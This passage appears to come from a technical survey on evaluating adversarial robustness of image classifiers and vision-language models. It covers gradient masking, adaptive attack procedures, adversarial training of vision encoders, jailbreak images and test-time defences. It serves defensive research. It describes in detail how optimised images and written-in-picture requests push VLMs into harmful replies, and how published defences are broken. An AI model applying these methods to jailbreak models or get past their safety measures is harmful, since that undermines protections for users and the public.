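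With an unlimited budget, an attack on an image classifier should succeed every time. At ε = 128/255, the attacker can already turn any picture into the same grey square, so the classifier can do no better than guess. In Gomes's tests, PGD with no limit still left the published defence Adversarial Interpolation with 4.0% accuracy. Doubling PGD's budget from 8/255 to 16/255 had also lowered accuracy only from 73.5% to 70.0%. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes APGD, cut accuracy to 39.0% at 8/255, where PGD had left it at 73.5%.

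In the unlimited-budget check, an attack may not bring a VLM's accuracy to zero, because the model may answer some questions without using the picture. But if accuracy at 128/255 is clearly above the model's score with a plain grey square, that still proves the attack is weak. The check can't prove that a jailbreak attack is weak, because we don't know in advance of any image that must make the model comply. A model that still refuses after an unlimited attack might refuse with every image.

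If adding steps still raises the attack's success rate, the attack has not converged. The 2019 guide recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. At 8/255, white-box attacks on photographs usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but the guide cites a case that needed a million. The same check applies to the number of random draws EOT uses at each step. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy under attack fell when the number of draws per step rose from one to four. The defence still did better than the one it was compared with, but more draws might lower its accuracy further.

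PGD's success rate can stop rising because the attack is stuck, so a plateau doesn't prove that the attack is good. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attacked networks trained with added noise to protect the privacy of their training data. On most of them, PGD's success rate rose to 100% as the number of steps increased. With some noise settings, it levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. Boenisch and colleagues traced such results to gradient masking, whereas earlier researchers had taken them as a sign that private training improves robustness.

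Some of these checks can run automatically. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six measurements, each with a suggested remedy:

| What to measure | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient on a few images | It is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| The loss at 100 random points very close to the image | It differs by 10% or more on average | EOT |
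| Every image the search passes through | An earlier image succeeded but the last one didn't | Return the best image |
| The lowest loss so far | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement | More steps or longer ones |
| Success on a stand-in and on the real defence | The image works only on the stand-in | A closer stand-in or a different loss |
| An attack with no budget | It still fails | A different loss |

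Suppose a targeted attack lowers its best loss from 6.0 to 1.0 over 100 steps, and the last ten steps take it from 1.2 to 1.0. Those ten steps account for 0.2/5.0, or 4%, of the improvement, so the attack needs to run for longer. Pintor and colleagues add that a stronger attack can still succeed even when none of the six measurements indicates a problem.

### Re-evaluating "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

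"Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence from 2024, had good evidence behind it by the usual standards. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and classifies them using several of the network's layers. It then combines the layers' scores with CrossMax, a rule meant to stop any one layer or class from dominating. The defence resisted AutoAttack, and its gradients looked meaningful to people, as those of robust models often do. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features.

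Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, began by plotting the loss around an image $x$. They chose one direction $d_1$ towards a known adversarial image and a random direction $d_2$ at right angles to it, and computed the loss at

$$x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2$$

for many values of α and β. The resulting surface was covered in large spikes, on which gradient descent has little hope. When they fixed the defence's random choices, the surface became much smoother, so most of the spikes came from the randomness. One significant dip remained where a search could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many random draws also removed most of the spikes and revealed the overall slope, which suggested that EOT would help.

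The remaining problem was CrossMax. The researchers replaced it with a simple average while computing the images, then tested the images on the complete defence. These images worked better than images computed on the defence directly, which is the transfer warning sign again. Their results at ε = 8/255 are averages over ten runs on 100 test images from each of two sets of small photographs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
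|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with tuned steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result for each image, including a separate APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD with many steps already beat AutoAttack, and every later improvement used a method researchers had known for years. The model's gradients looked meaningful even though it had very little robustness.

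An earlier version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each one's pixel budget from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore grow to several times the limit, and the reported accuracy was too low. One of the defence's designers found the mistake. In the corrected version, one program saves the finished images, and a separate program scores them on the original defence. For a VLM, the second program should also load the images from ordinary image files and check that every pixel's change is within the budget.

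### Passing the checklist

After Athalye and colleagues published their warning signs of masking, designers of random defences began to cite the absence of these signs as proof that their defences did not rely on it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence that relies on masking without showing the signs.

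Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside a network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its designers had found none of five signs: one-step attacks beating iterative ones, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, failures with no budget limit, success by random search, and no gain from a larger budget. Popovic and colleagues trained one network with the noise and one without, then attacked both at ε = 4/255:

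| Network | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 50.9% | Not needed |
| Adversarial training and noise | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add almost ten points of robust accuracy, but with 25 draws per step, the noisy network did about six points worse than the one without noise. Four other ways of adding noise, tested at this budget, also did worse than no noise.

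The noise probably weakened PGD without stopping it, which would explain why the warning signs didn't appear. PGD could still beat a one-step attack, do better with a larger budget and succeed with an unlimited one, while missing some adversarial images at every budget. The signs come from comparing attacks, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the attacks share. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but they don't claim this would make it complete.

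The noisy network has some robustness, keeping 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, but the claim that the noise had improved it was false. An evaluator can detect this kind of error only by attacking the model with and without the part that is supposed to help.

### Cases with a known solution

A more direct way to test an attack is to run it on a problem known to have a solution. Carlini and colleagues built such problems by brute force for the GPT-2 test described earlier, in which text attacks missed most of the known solutions. They took many short passages from Wikipedia, put either every possible token string or a million random ones in front of each passage, and recorded which token the model produced next.

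Some passages almost always lead to the same next token. GPT-2, for instance, nearly always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket if the earlier text opened one. The researchers chose rare outputs like this, which occurred for about one string in a million, and tested whether the attacks could find a string that produced them.

For images, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* plants the solution instead of searching for it. For each test picture, the method in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* is as follows:

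1. Make random copies of the picture that stay well inside the budget, and a few that lie exactly at its limit.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner copies one label and the outer copies another, with no mistakes.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered picture.

Each outer copy is an adversarial image within the budget, so a strong attack should find at least one. The researchers count an attack as passing if it succeeds on 95% of pictures. They tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed.

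One attack found an adversarial image in only 4% of cases. Its code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the model during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded in every case. The defence's robust accuracy then fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

The difficulty of the planted problem also matters, because any attack will pass if adversarial images are too common, and even a good attack may fail if they are too rare. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. The evaluator then gives random search a similar number of attempts. If random search does about as well, the attack's success is not evidence that it is effective.

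A defence with a detector needs two tests: one where the attack must avoid triggering the detector and one where it must trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector can pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. One published attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and it lowered the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

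Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is sound. One attack passed even though its designers had used it incorrectly, by pushing images away from the model's own answer rather than from the correct one. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test couldn't detect this because the new classifier always starts with the right answer.

To apply the method to a VLM, an evaluator could keep the vision encoder and any image-cleaning step but replace the language model with a small trained layer. This would show whether the attack can get through the image path, including any rounding or random resizing, but not whether it can affect the language model.

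An evaluator could apply the GPT-2 method to the whole VLM by showing it many random images within the perturbation budget around one photograph and recording the first word of each reply. Suppose three images in 100,000 change the answer from "red" to "orange". The evaluator would then know that "orange" is possible, and could test whether the attack produces it when starting from the original photograph. At the earlier figure of 9.5 TFLOPs for a forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model, finding one such case would take about as much computation as 95 attacks of 500 steps. Using only a few cases, or a smaller model with the same defence, would make this more practical.

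Random images are unlikely to produce jailbreaks. To check a jailbreak attack, the evaluator can instead run it on the same model without its defence, or on an intentionally weakened copy, and confirm that it succeeds there. Success shows that the code and the loss work, but not that the attack can overcome the defence.

### An order of work for adaptive evaluation

Fixed collections of old attacks are a poor substitute for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks broke twelve recent language-model defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. Most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Even an attack described as adaptive may not be enough. Nearly all of the thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but their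 designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence.

An evaluator could work in this order:

1. Write down the claim, including the attacker's goal and access, the pixel budget and the rule for success. Reproduce the defence's published results, with and without the original attack.
2. Attack the same model without the defence. If this fails, fix the attack before going any further.
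3. Read the defence's code and list the reasons why it might stop a standard attack. Switch off its parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. In "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", these were the randomness and CrossMax.
4. Check the gradients on a few images. Use BPDA if they are missing and EOT if they vary, and fix the random choices temporarily to confirm that the attack works without them.
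5. Choose a loss that gets better only when the attacker gets closer to the goal. If a perfect search could minimise the loss and still fail, as when a model writes an agreeable opening and then gives no answer, more computation won't help.
6. Start with an attack close to plain gradient descent on the whole defended system. Add complexity only to solve a problem that a simpler attack has revealed.
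7. Increase the steps, restarts and random draws until the results stop changing. Try several step sizes and at least one different loss.
8. Compare the attack with one-step, transferred, random and gradient-free attacks, and repeat it at larger budgets. If any warning sign appears, return to the third step.
9. Test the attack on cases with a known solution.
10. Save the images, check them against the budget and score them on the complete defence. Count a model as correct on an image only if it withstands every attack.

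Combining the attacks image by image can greatly lower the measured accuracy. If two attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 images, with no images in common, its accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 40% when an image counts as correct only if the model resists both.

If the designers change the defence after seeing the results, the evaluator has to redesign the attack, because the change may have fixed only the weakness that the old attack used. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which loses its value once people have tuned a model on it.

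It is unclear how much of this work software can do. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested a language-model agent that followed four steps modelled on a human attacker's. The agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 in researchers' original code. Those figures are for models from early 2025, and a current agent might do much better.

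## Vision encoders trained on adversarial images

Developers who use adversarial training on a VLM usually update only its vision encoder. This defence adds no random or rounding step, so an evaluator can attack the model with ordinary gradients. Its reported robustness is therefore easier to check than that of most defences. However, the robustness is only partial, and the training somewhat reduces performance on ordinary images.

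### An inner search and an outer update

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on a set of images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack, in which the training program keeps the weights fixed and runs PGD on each picture to raise the loss. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It attacks the next batch using the updated weights, so the model can't simply memorise one set of adversarial images.

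PGD only approximates the maximum loss, and a poor approximation can make the training fail. Gomes's network was trained against a one-step attack and learned to resist it, but had no robustness to PGD.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) perturbs each training image with ten PGD steps of 1/255, within a budget of 2/255 or 4/255. At 4/255, crossing the whole allowed range takes eight steps, so ten are enough. Each image needs about 11 passes through the encoder instead of one. Training went through ImageNet's 1.28 million images twice, which took about 28 million passes, or about 0.2% of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training.

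### Keeping the label or keeping the features

TeCoA, a method from 2023, trains CLIP to keep giving the right label. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector $f(x)$ with a text vector $t_k$ for each class name $k$. For a picture of class $y$, TeCoA's loss on the altered version $x'$ is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x'),\, t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x'),\, t_k)}}$$

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with using the resulting encoder in a VLM. The loss involves only ImageNet's class names, so training may distort features that matter for other tasks. The loss also ignores the length of the encoder's output vector. If training changed an image's vector from (3, 4) to (30, 40), its cosine with every text vector would stay the same, but a VLM's connector would receive an input ten times larger than the one it was trained on.

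Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, and trains the new one to produce the original features even when the picture has been altered:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(x') - f_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The unaltered picture is itself within the budget, so a low loss also keeps the features of ordinary pictures close to the originals.

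The two losses lead to different training images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) measured the difference with cosine similarity. An unaltered image scored 0.285 against its label. TeCoA's search lowered that score to 0.120, but the altered image still scored 0.597 against the original. FARE's search lowered the label score only to 0.170, but its altered image scored just 0.271 against the original. FARE's encoder therefore trains on images that have lost more than the information identifying their main object.

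To defend an existing VLM, the developer replaces its CLIP encoder with the new one and changes nothing else. This works only if the connector still receives roughly the features it expects. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the average squared distance from the original features, with these results for the encoders trained at 4/255:

| Encoder | Ordinary pictures | Under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
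| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 81.9 |

FARE's features on attacked images stay closer to the original CLIP features than TeCoA's do on clean images. This comparison may favor FARE, because FARE is trained to minimize that distance. Its loss also covers only the class token, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors. In early experiments, adding the patch vectors to the loss took more memory and brought no improvement.

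### Attacking in stages

The real test is an attack on the complete VLM. Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo and followed gradients from the language model's output back to the pixels. For captions, the attack had four stages:

1. Run APGD for 100 steps against one of the five human-written captions for the photograph. Use half-precision arithmetic, which is fast but less exact.
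2. Drop the picture if its caption score has fallen below a threshold, which is 10 for COCO photographs.
3. Repeat this for the other human captions.
4. Attack the remaining pictures again in single precision, starting from the most damaging image found so far.

For questions, they used the five most common human answers in the same way and added targeted attacks towards irrelevant one-word replies.

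Against an undefended model, the staged attack succeeds early on most pictures, so its slow final stage runs only where needed. It took 40 minutes, while an older attack that used single precision throughout took about five hours on average. The staged attack was also much stronger, lowering the caption score of OpenFlamingo with FARE to 21.7 at ε = 4/255, compared with 55.6 for the older attack. Testing with only the older attack would have made the defence look more than twice as good.

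LLaVA's scores under the staged attack were:

| Encoder and training budget | Captions, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
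| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE's clearest advantage over TeCoA is on ordinary images. Under attack, models using FARE write better captions, but models using the two encoders trained at 4/255 answer questions about equally well. Neither encoder comes close to preserving normal performance, and under attacks at 4/255 the better FARE encoder keeps about 40% of its caption score on unattacked images.

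Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to write six chosen sentences, on 25 pictures each, using 10,000 APGD steps per attempt. The undefended model wrote the chosen sentence every time at perturbation budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255. With only 500 steps at 2/255, the attack succeeded 59.3% of the time, so a shorter test would have understated the model's vulnerability. The TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255 withstood all 150 attempts at both budgets. Against the encoders trained at 2/255, attacks at 4/255 succeeded 3.3% of the time for TeCoA and 2.0% for FARE.

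### Larger encoders and other training goals

FARE's training is short because long training could destroy what CLIP has learned. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, instead used two large encoders trained on adversarial images from the start, first using web-scale data and then ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. They trained LLaVA's connector and language model on each encoder's features so that the language model could adapt to them.

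They first checked that the encoders were suitable, by training a matrix $W$ to turn a robust encoder's features $f_r(x)$ into CLIP's features $f_c(x)$:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f_c(x) - W f_r(x) \rVert_2^2$$

This matrix lets an encoder classify images using CLIP's text vectors. The two large encoders kept most of their robustness after the conversion, while smaller ones trained only on ImageNet lost much of theirs.

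The staged attack gave these caption scores for the finished VLMs on COCO:

| Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Robust-LLaVA, 632 million parameters | 108.4 | 88.7 | 73.6 | 43.9 |
| Robust-LLaVA, 1 billion parameters | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 |

This is by far the largest improvement over FARE. At 4/255, the larger version also answered 49.3% of VQAv2 questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for FARE. The cause of the gain is hard to identify because the encoder is about three times the size of CLIP's, was trained on far more adversarial images, and was paired with a retrained language model.

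Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, kept CLIP's architecture and changed the training goal. During training, a small VLM describes both the original picture $x$ and an altered one, $x'$. The altered picture might show a tray of food that the model takes for a skateboarder. AdPO treats the description of the original, $y_w$, as the preferred reply and the description of the altered picture, $y_l$, as the rejected one. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy, its first loss is

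$$L_P = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x')}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to describe the tray correctly and less likely to describe a skateboarder in the altered picture. A second loss, $-\log \pi(y_w \mid x')$, trains it to give the correct description of the altered picture too. Only the encoder's weights change, so a developer can move the encoder into a larger VLM afterwards.

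With AdPO's encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 109.2 for captions on ordinary pictures, 65.3 under attack at 2/255 and 47.8 under attack at 4/255, all higher than with FARE. On VQAv2 at 4/255, AdPO's lead was small (32.4% against 30.5%), and FARE was slightly ahead on questions about text in pictures. The FARE scores in *AdPO* match the published ones exactly, so Liu and colleagues probably didn't measure them again. If so, some of the gap could come from a different sample of pictures or a slightly weaker attack.

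Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine the FARE loss with captions. Their method, DAFT, compares the altered picture with its own caption, $t_{\text{right}}$, and with the most similar wrong caption in the batch, $t_{\text{wrong}}$:

$$L_{\text{caption}} = \max\left(\cos(f(x'), t_{\text{wrong}}) - \cos(f(x'), t_{\text{right}}) + 0.2,\; 0\right)$$

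This loss term is zero when the right caption scores at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one. If the right caption scores 0.30 and the wrong one 0.25, the lead is 0.15 short of that, so the term is 0.15. The full loss is this term plus half of FARE's loss.

Wang and colleagues retrained FARE on the same photographs as DAFT, which makes the comparison fairer. Averaged over two sets of captions, DAFT scored 41.5 to FARE's 39.2 at 2/255, 32.7 to 30.6 at 4/255, and 20.6 to 18.8 at 8/255. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be noise, but DAFT scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons under attack. On ordinary pictures, it did slightly worse than FARE in all six datasets. DAFT's added robustness may therefore come more from giving up ordinary performance than from improving the trade-off between the two.

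### Training the language model to refuse

Making an encoder robust doesn't train the language model to refuse harmful requests. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, trained the connector and the language model instead. Their method, E2AT (ProEAT in an earlier version of the paper), pairs 520 harmful questions with ImageNet pictures, alters the pictures with PGD at 8/255 and adds text suffixes computed with GCG. The model learns to refuse these inputs while it continues to train on ordinary conversations. Training gives more weight to whichever of these two goals has recently had the higher loss.

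E2AT lowered LLaVA's overall attack success rate on JailBreakV-28K, a fixed collection of jailbreaks, from 45.2% to 5.4%. Accuracy on a test of ordinary conversation rose slightly, from 54.5% to 57.7%. But none of the jailbreaks was computed against the defended model. Three of the five types are text jailbreaks first written for language models. The other two put harmful content in the image, as writing or as a related picture, without optimising the pixels.

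The results therefore show that E2AT resists known jailbreaks, but they are little evidence of whether it resists images optimised against it. They also don't show that training on adversarial images was the reason for this resistance. Both kinds of picture had an attack success rate of 0% against VLGuard, which trains on ordinary examples of safe and unsafe requests, compared with 18% and 0% against E2AT. E2AT was much better than VLGuard at resisting the text jailbreaks. The E2AT model is differentiable, so an evaluator with the weights could run the missing white-box test with existing code.

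### How far to trust the scores

The table below compares the tests of each defence:

| Defence | Training budget | Attack on the defended model | Test budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 2/255 or 4/255 | Whole VLM, 100 steps per stage; 10,000 for chosen sentences | 2/255, 4/255 |
| Robust-LLaVA | 4/255 | Whole VLM, 100 steps per stage; 10,000 for chosen sentences | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
| AdPO | 2/255 or 4/255 | Whole VLM, 100 steps; 10,000 for chosen sentences | 2/255, 4/255 |
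| DAFT | 4/255 | Whole VLM, two stages of 100 steps | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
| E2AT | 8/255 | Ready-made jailbreaks only | None |

The four encoder defences have better evidence than most. An encoder trained on adversarial images runs the same kind of computation as an undefended one, with different weights, so attacking it doesn't require BPDA or EOT. The attack that leaves the defended model with a caption score of 57 reduces the undefended model's score to 4, which shows that the attack code works. The scores also fall steadily as the budget grows, as expected.

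Three other facts make gradient masking less likely. FARE and AdPO train on images that change the encoder's features, but the tests attack the language model's answers, so the encoders haven't simply learned to resist the test. Liu and colleagues tried three different attacks on AdPO, and VQAv2 accuracy stayed between 32.4% and 33.1%. Malik and colleagues, who did not design FARE, also found it robust, although their caption score at 4/255 was somewhat lower than its designers' (35.1 compared with 40.9).

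All these scores are still upper bounds, and they depend heavily on attack strength. In some of their experiments, Malik and colleagues ran a single half-precision attack, which left FARE with a caption score of 61.1 at 4/255, compared with 35.1 under the full staged attack. Mei and colleagues found that images computed on TeCoA hurt FARE more than images computed on FARE itself, which is another reason to expect that better attacks exist.

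Most of this evidence also comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Newer VLMs often train the encoder together with the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after such training, which would need its own test.

### Larger changes and jailbreak images

The protection weakens when image changes exceed the limit used in training. At 8/255, twice that limit, FARE keeps only about 15% of its caption score and the larger Robust-LLaVA about 43%. With changes of that size, Malik and colleagues made LLaVA with FARE write a chosen sentence in 12% of attempts, but never succeeded with Robust-LLaVA. A user might notice such changes, so FARE's designers could still be right that it stops inconspicuous attacks of this kind.

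A malicious user doesn't need to be inconspicuous. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised jailbreak images against LLaVA with each encoder, using an older universal attack, and counted harmful replies to 40 requests:

| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

Up to 32/255, the images had almost no effect on the defended models. This is surprising because the encoders were trained at only 4/255, and much smaller changes ruin the defended models' captions. The attack may be weak, since at 16/255 it raised harmful replies on undefended LLaVA to only 60%, whereas Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak images succeeded 92% of the time on another undefended LLaVA at 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that their test is preliminary and may overestimate robustness.

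Malik and colleagues used the same attack at 128/255, where an attacker can replace most of the picture. They optimised the image to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then gave each model 1,200 prompts meant to draw out toxic text. The undefended model wrote toxic replies to 503 of them, FARE to 299 and the larger Robust-LLaVA to 137. A similar attack almost completely failed on undefended Qwen2-VL when Cui and colleagues tested it with harmful requests, so stronger losses might make the attack much more effective here too.

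### Harmful requests written in the picture

Adversarial training of the encoder offers no clear protection against images that contain a harmful request in plain writing, because these images have no hidden change to resist and a good encoder should read the words correctly. In Lu and colleagues' tests, FigStep attacks of this type succeeded 36% of the time against undefended LLaVA and 34% of the time against LLaVA with a FARE encoder. On Bunny, a smaller VLM, the rate fell from 42% to 38%.

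On a third model, mPLUG-Owl2, it fell from 32% to 4%. Lu and colleagues attribute this drop to the way the model's developers trained the encoder and language model together. The robust encoder might also have become worse at reading, since the model's accuracy on ordinary conversation dropped from 65.0% to 58.4%.

Robust-LLaVA, too, may comply less often partly because it can't read the request. HADES, an attack that combines harmful writing with a harmful picture, succeeded 62.4% of the time on undefended LLaVA, 55.9% with FARE and 48.1% with the larger Robust-LLaVA. But Robust-LLaVA's accuracy on harmless questions about text in pictures was also much lower, at 24.3% compared with 44.1% for the undefended model.

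### The cost on ordinary pictures

Adversarial training harms reading most, perhaps because recognizing letters depends on fine detail. FARE trained at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text from 37.1% to 27.6% in its designers' tests, a loss of about a quarter. Caption scores fell by 11% and VQAv2 accuracy by 8%. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object was in a picture.

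Training with smaller perturbations reduces the loss of performance on ordinary pictures. FARE trained at 2/255 kept a caption score of 109.9 on ordinary pictures, but under attack at 4/255 it scored 31.0, compared with 40.9 for FARE trained at 4/255. Some methods lose more accuracy under attack than they gain on ordinary pictures. In Waseda and colleagues' tests of CLIP as a classifier, TGA-ZSR averaged 51.1% on ordinary pictures from datasets it hadn't trained on, compared with 43.3% for TeCoA. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, TGA-ZSR's accuracy fell to 10.3% and TeCoA's to 21.8%.

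Resistance to small adversarial changes didn't carry over to fog. Malik and colleagues added artificial fog to photographs, and from the lightest to the heaviest fog, caption scores fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 57% with the larger Robust-LLaVA and 84% with FARE. Under JPEG compression, however, both robust encoders lost less than CLIP.

Malik and colleagues recovered most of the lost caption quality by giving the VLM both the larger Robust-LLaVA encoder and CLIP, but the model lost most of its robustness. The caption score on ordinary pictures rose from 110.4 to 125.9, almost the same as with CLIP alone. Under a half-precision attack at 4/255, the score fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone. The language model uses both sets of features, so the attacker only has to corrupt CLIP's.

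## Defences applied when the model is used

Training an encoder on adversarial images takes computation and makes the model somewhat worse on ordinary pictures. Test-time defences are meant to avoid both problems by changing the image, the prompt or the computation each time someone uses the model. Some have impressive published scores, but many of those scores come from attacks computed as if the defence didn't exist.

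### How the defences work

Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the model receives the picture. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* presents DiffCAP, which adds Gaussian noise to the picture a little at a time. After each addition, it compares the vision encoder's feature vector with the previous one. When two successive vectors are nearly the same, the noise has probably masked the attack. A diffusion model, trained to turn noisy pictures into natural ones, then removes the noise, and the VLM answers from the cleaned picture.

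A counter-perturbation uses the attacker's own method on the picture. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found that weak random noise moves the features of an adversarial image less than those of an ordinary one, which they call false stability. Their defence, TTC (test-time counterattack), adds random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 and measures the relative movement:

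$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x+n) - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

Suppose the feature vector has length 10. If the noise moves it by 2.5, τ is 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so TTC treats the picture as ordinary and passes on the noisy copy. If the noise moves it by 1.2, τ is 0.12, and TTC takes two gradient steps to push the features as far as possible from their starting point while keeping the change to the picture within 4/255. Encoder-only attacks use much the same loss, but the defender uses it to try to move the features out of a region the attacker chose. The final change is a weighted average of the starting noise and the results of the two steps, with about 87% of the weight on the last step.

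R-TPT adjusts the prompt and pools the answers from many versions of the picture. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, designed it for CLIP used as a classifier. For each picture, the method is:

1. Make a batch of 64 views, consisting of the picture and randomly altered copies of it.
2. Select the views on which CLIP is most confident, meaning that the class probabilities have the lowest entropy.
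3. Turn the words "a photo of a", which come before each class name, into adjustable vectors, and take one gradient step that makes CLIP more confident on the selected views.
4. Classify the views with the new prompt and average the results, giving more weight to views whose features resemble those of other views.

An older method called TPT lowered the entropy of the average prediction, $\bar{p}$. Sheng and colleagues show that for $B$ views this quantity has two parts:

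$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left[ H(p_b) + \text{KL}(p_b \,\Vert\, \bar{p}) \right]$$

The KL term measures how far each view's prediction is from the average. Suppose the model assigns an attacked picture 90% "dog" and 10% "cat", and assigns a crop of it the reverse. The average prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.693, of which 0.325 is the uncertainty within each view and 0.368 is the disagreement between them, which the KL term measures. Reducing this disagreement would pull the crop's correct prediction towards the original's wrong one, so R-TPT leaves out the KL term.

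PDA takes a vote over rephrased and simplified questions. It relies on the idea that an image computed for one wording may fail with another. An encoder-only attack should be a hard test of this idea, because every version of the question would be about the same corrupted image.

### Scores on CLIP as a classifier

Most published numbers are for CLIP choosing a class name, with no language model involved. Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 image sets. Under attack at 1/255, average accuracy rose from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, they used five counterattack steps instead of two, and accuracy under attack reached 20.6%.

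Ordinary accuracy fell more on ImageNet than it did on average, from 59.7% to 49.4% with two counterattack steps and to 34.0% with five. The right number of steps depends on the attacker's budget, which the defender doesn't know.

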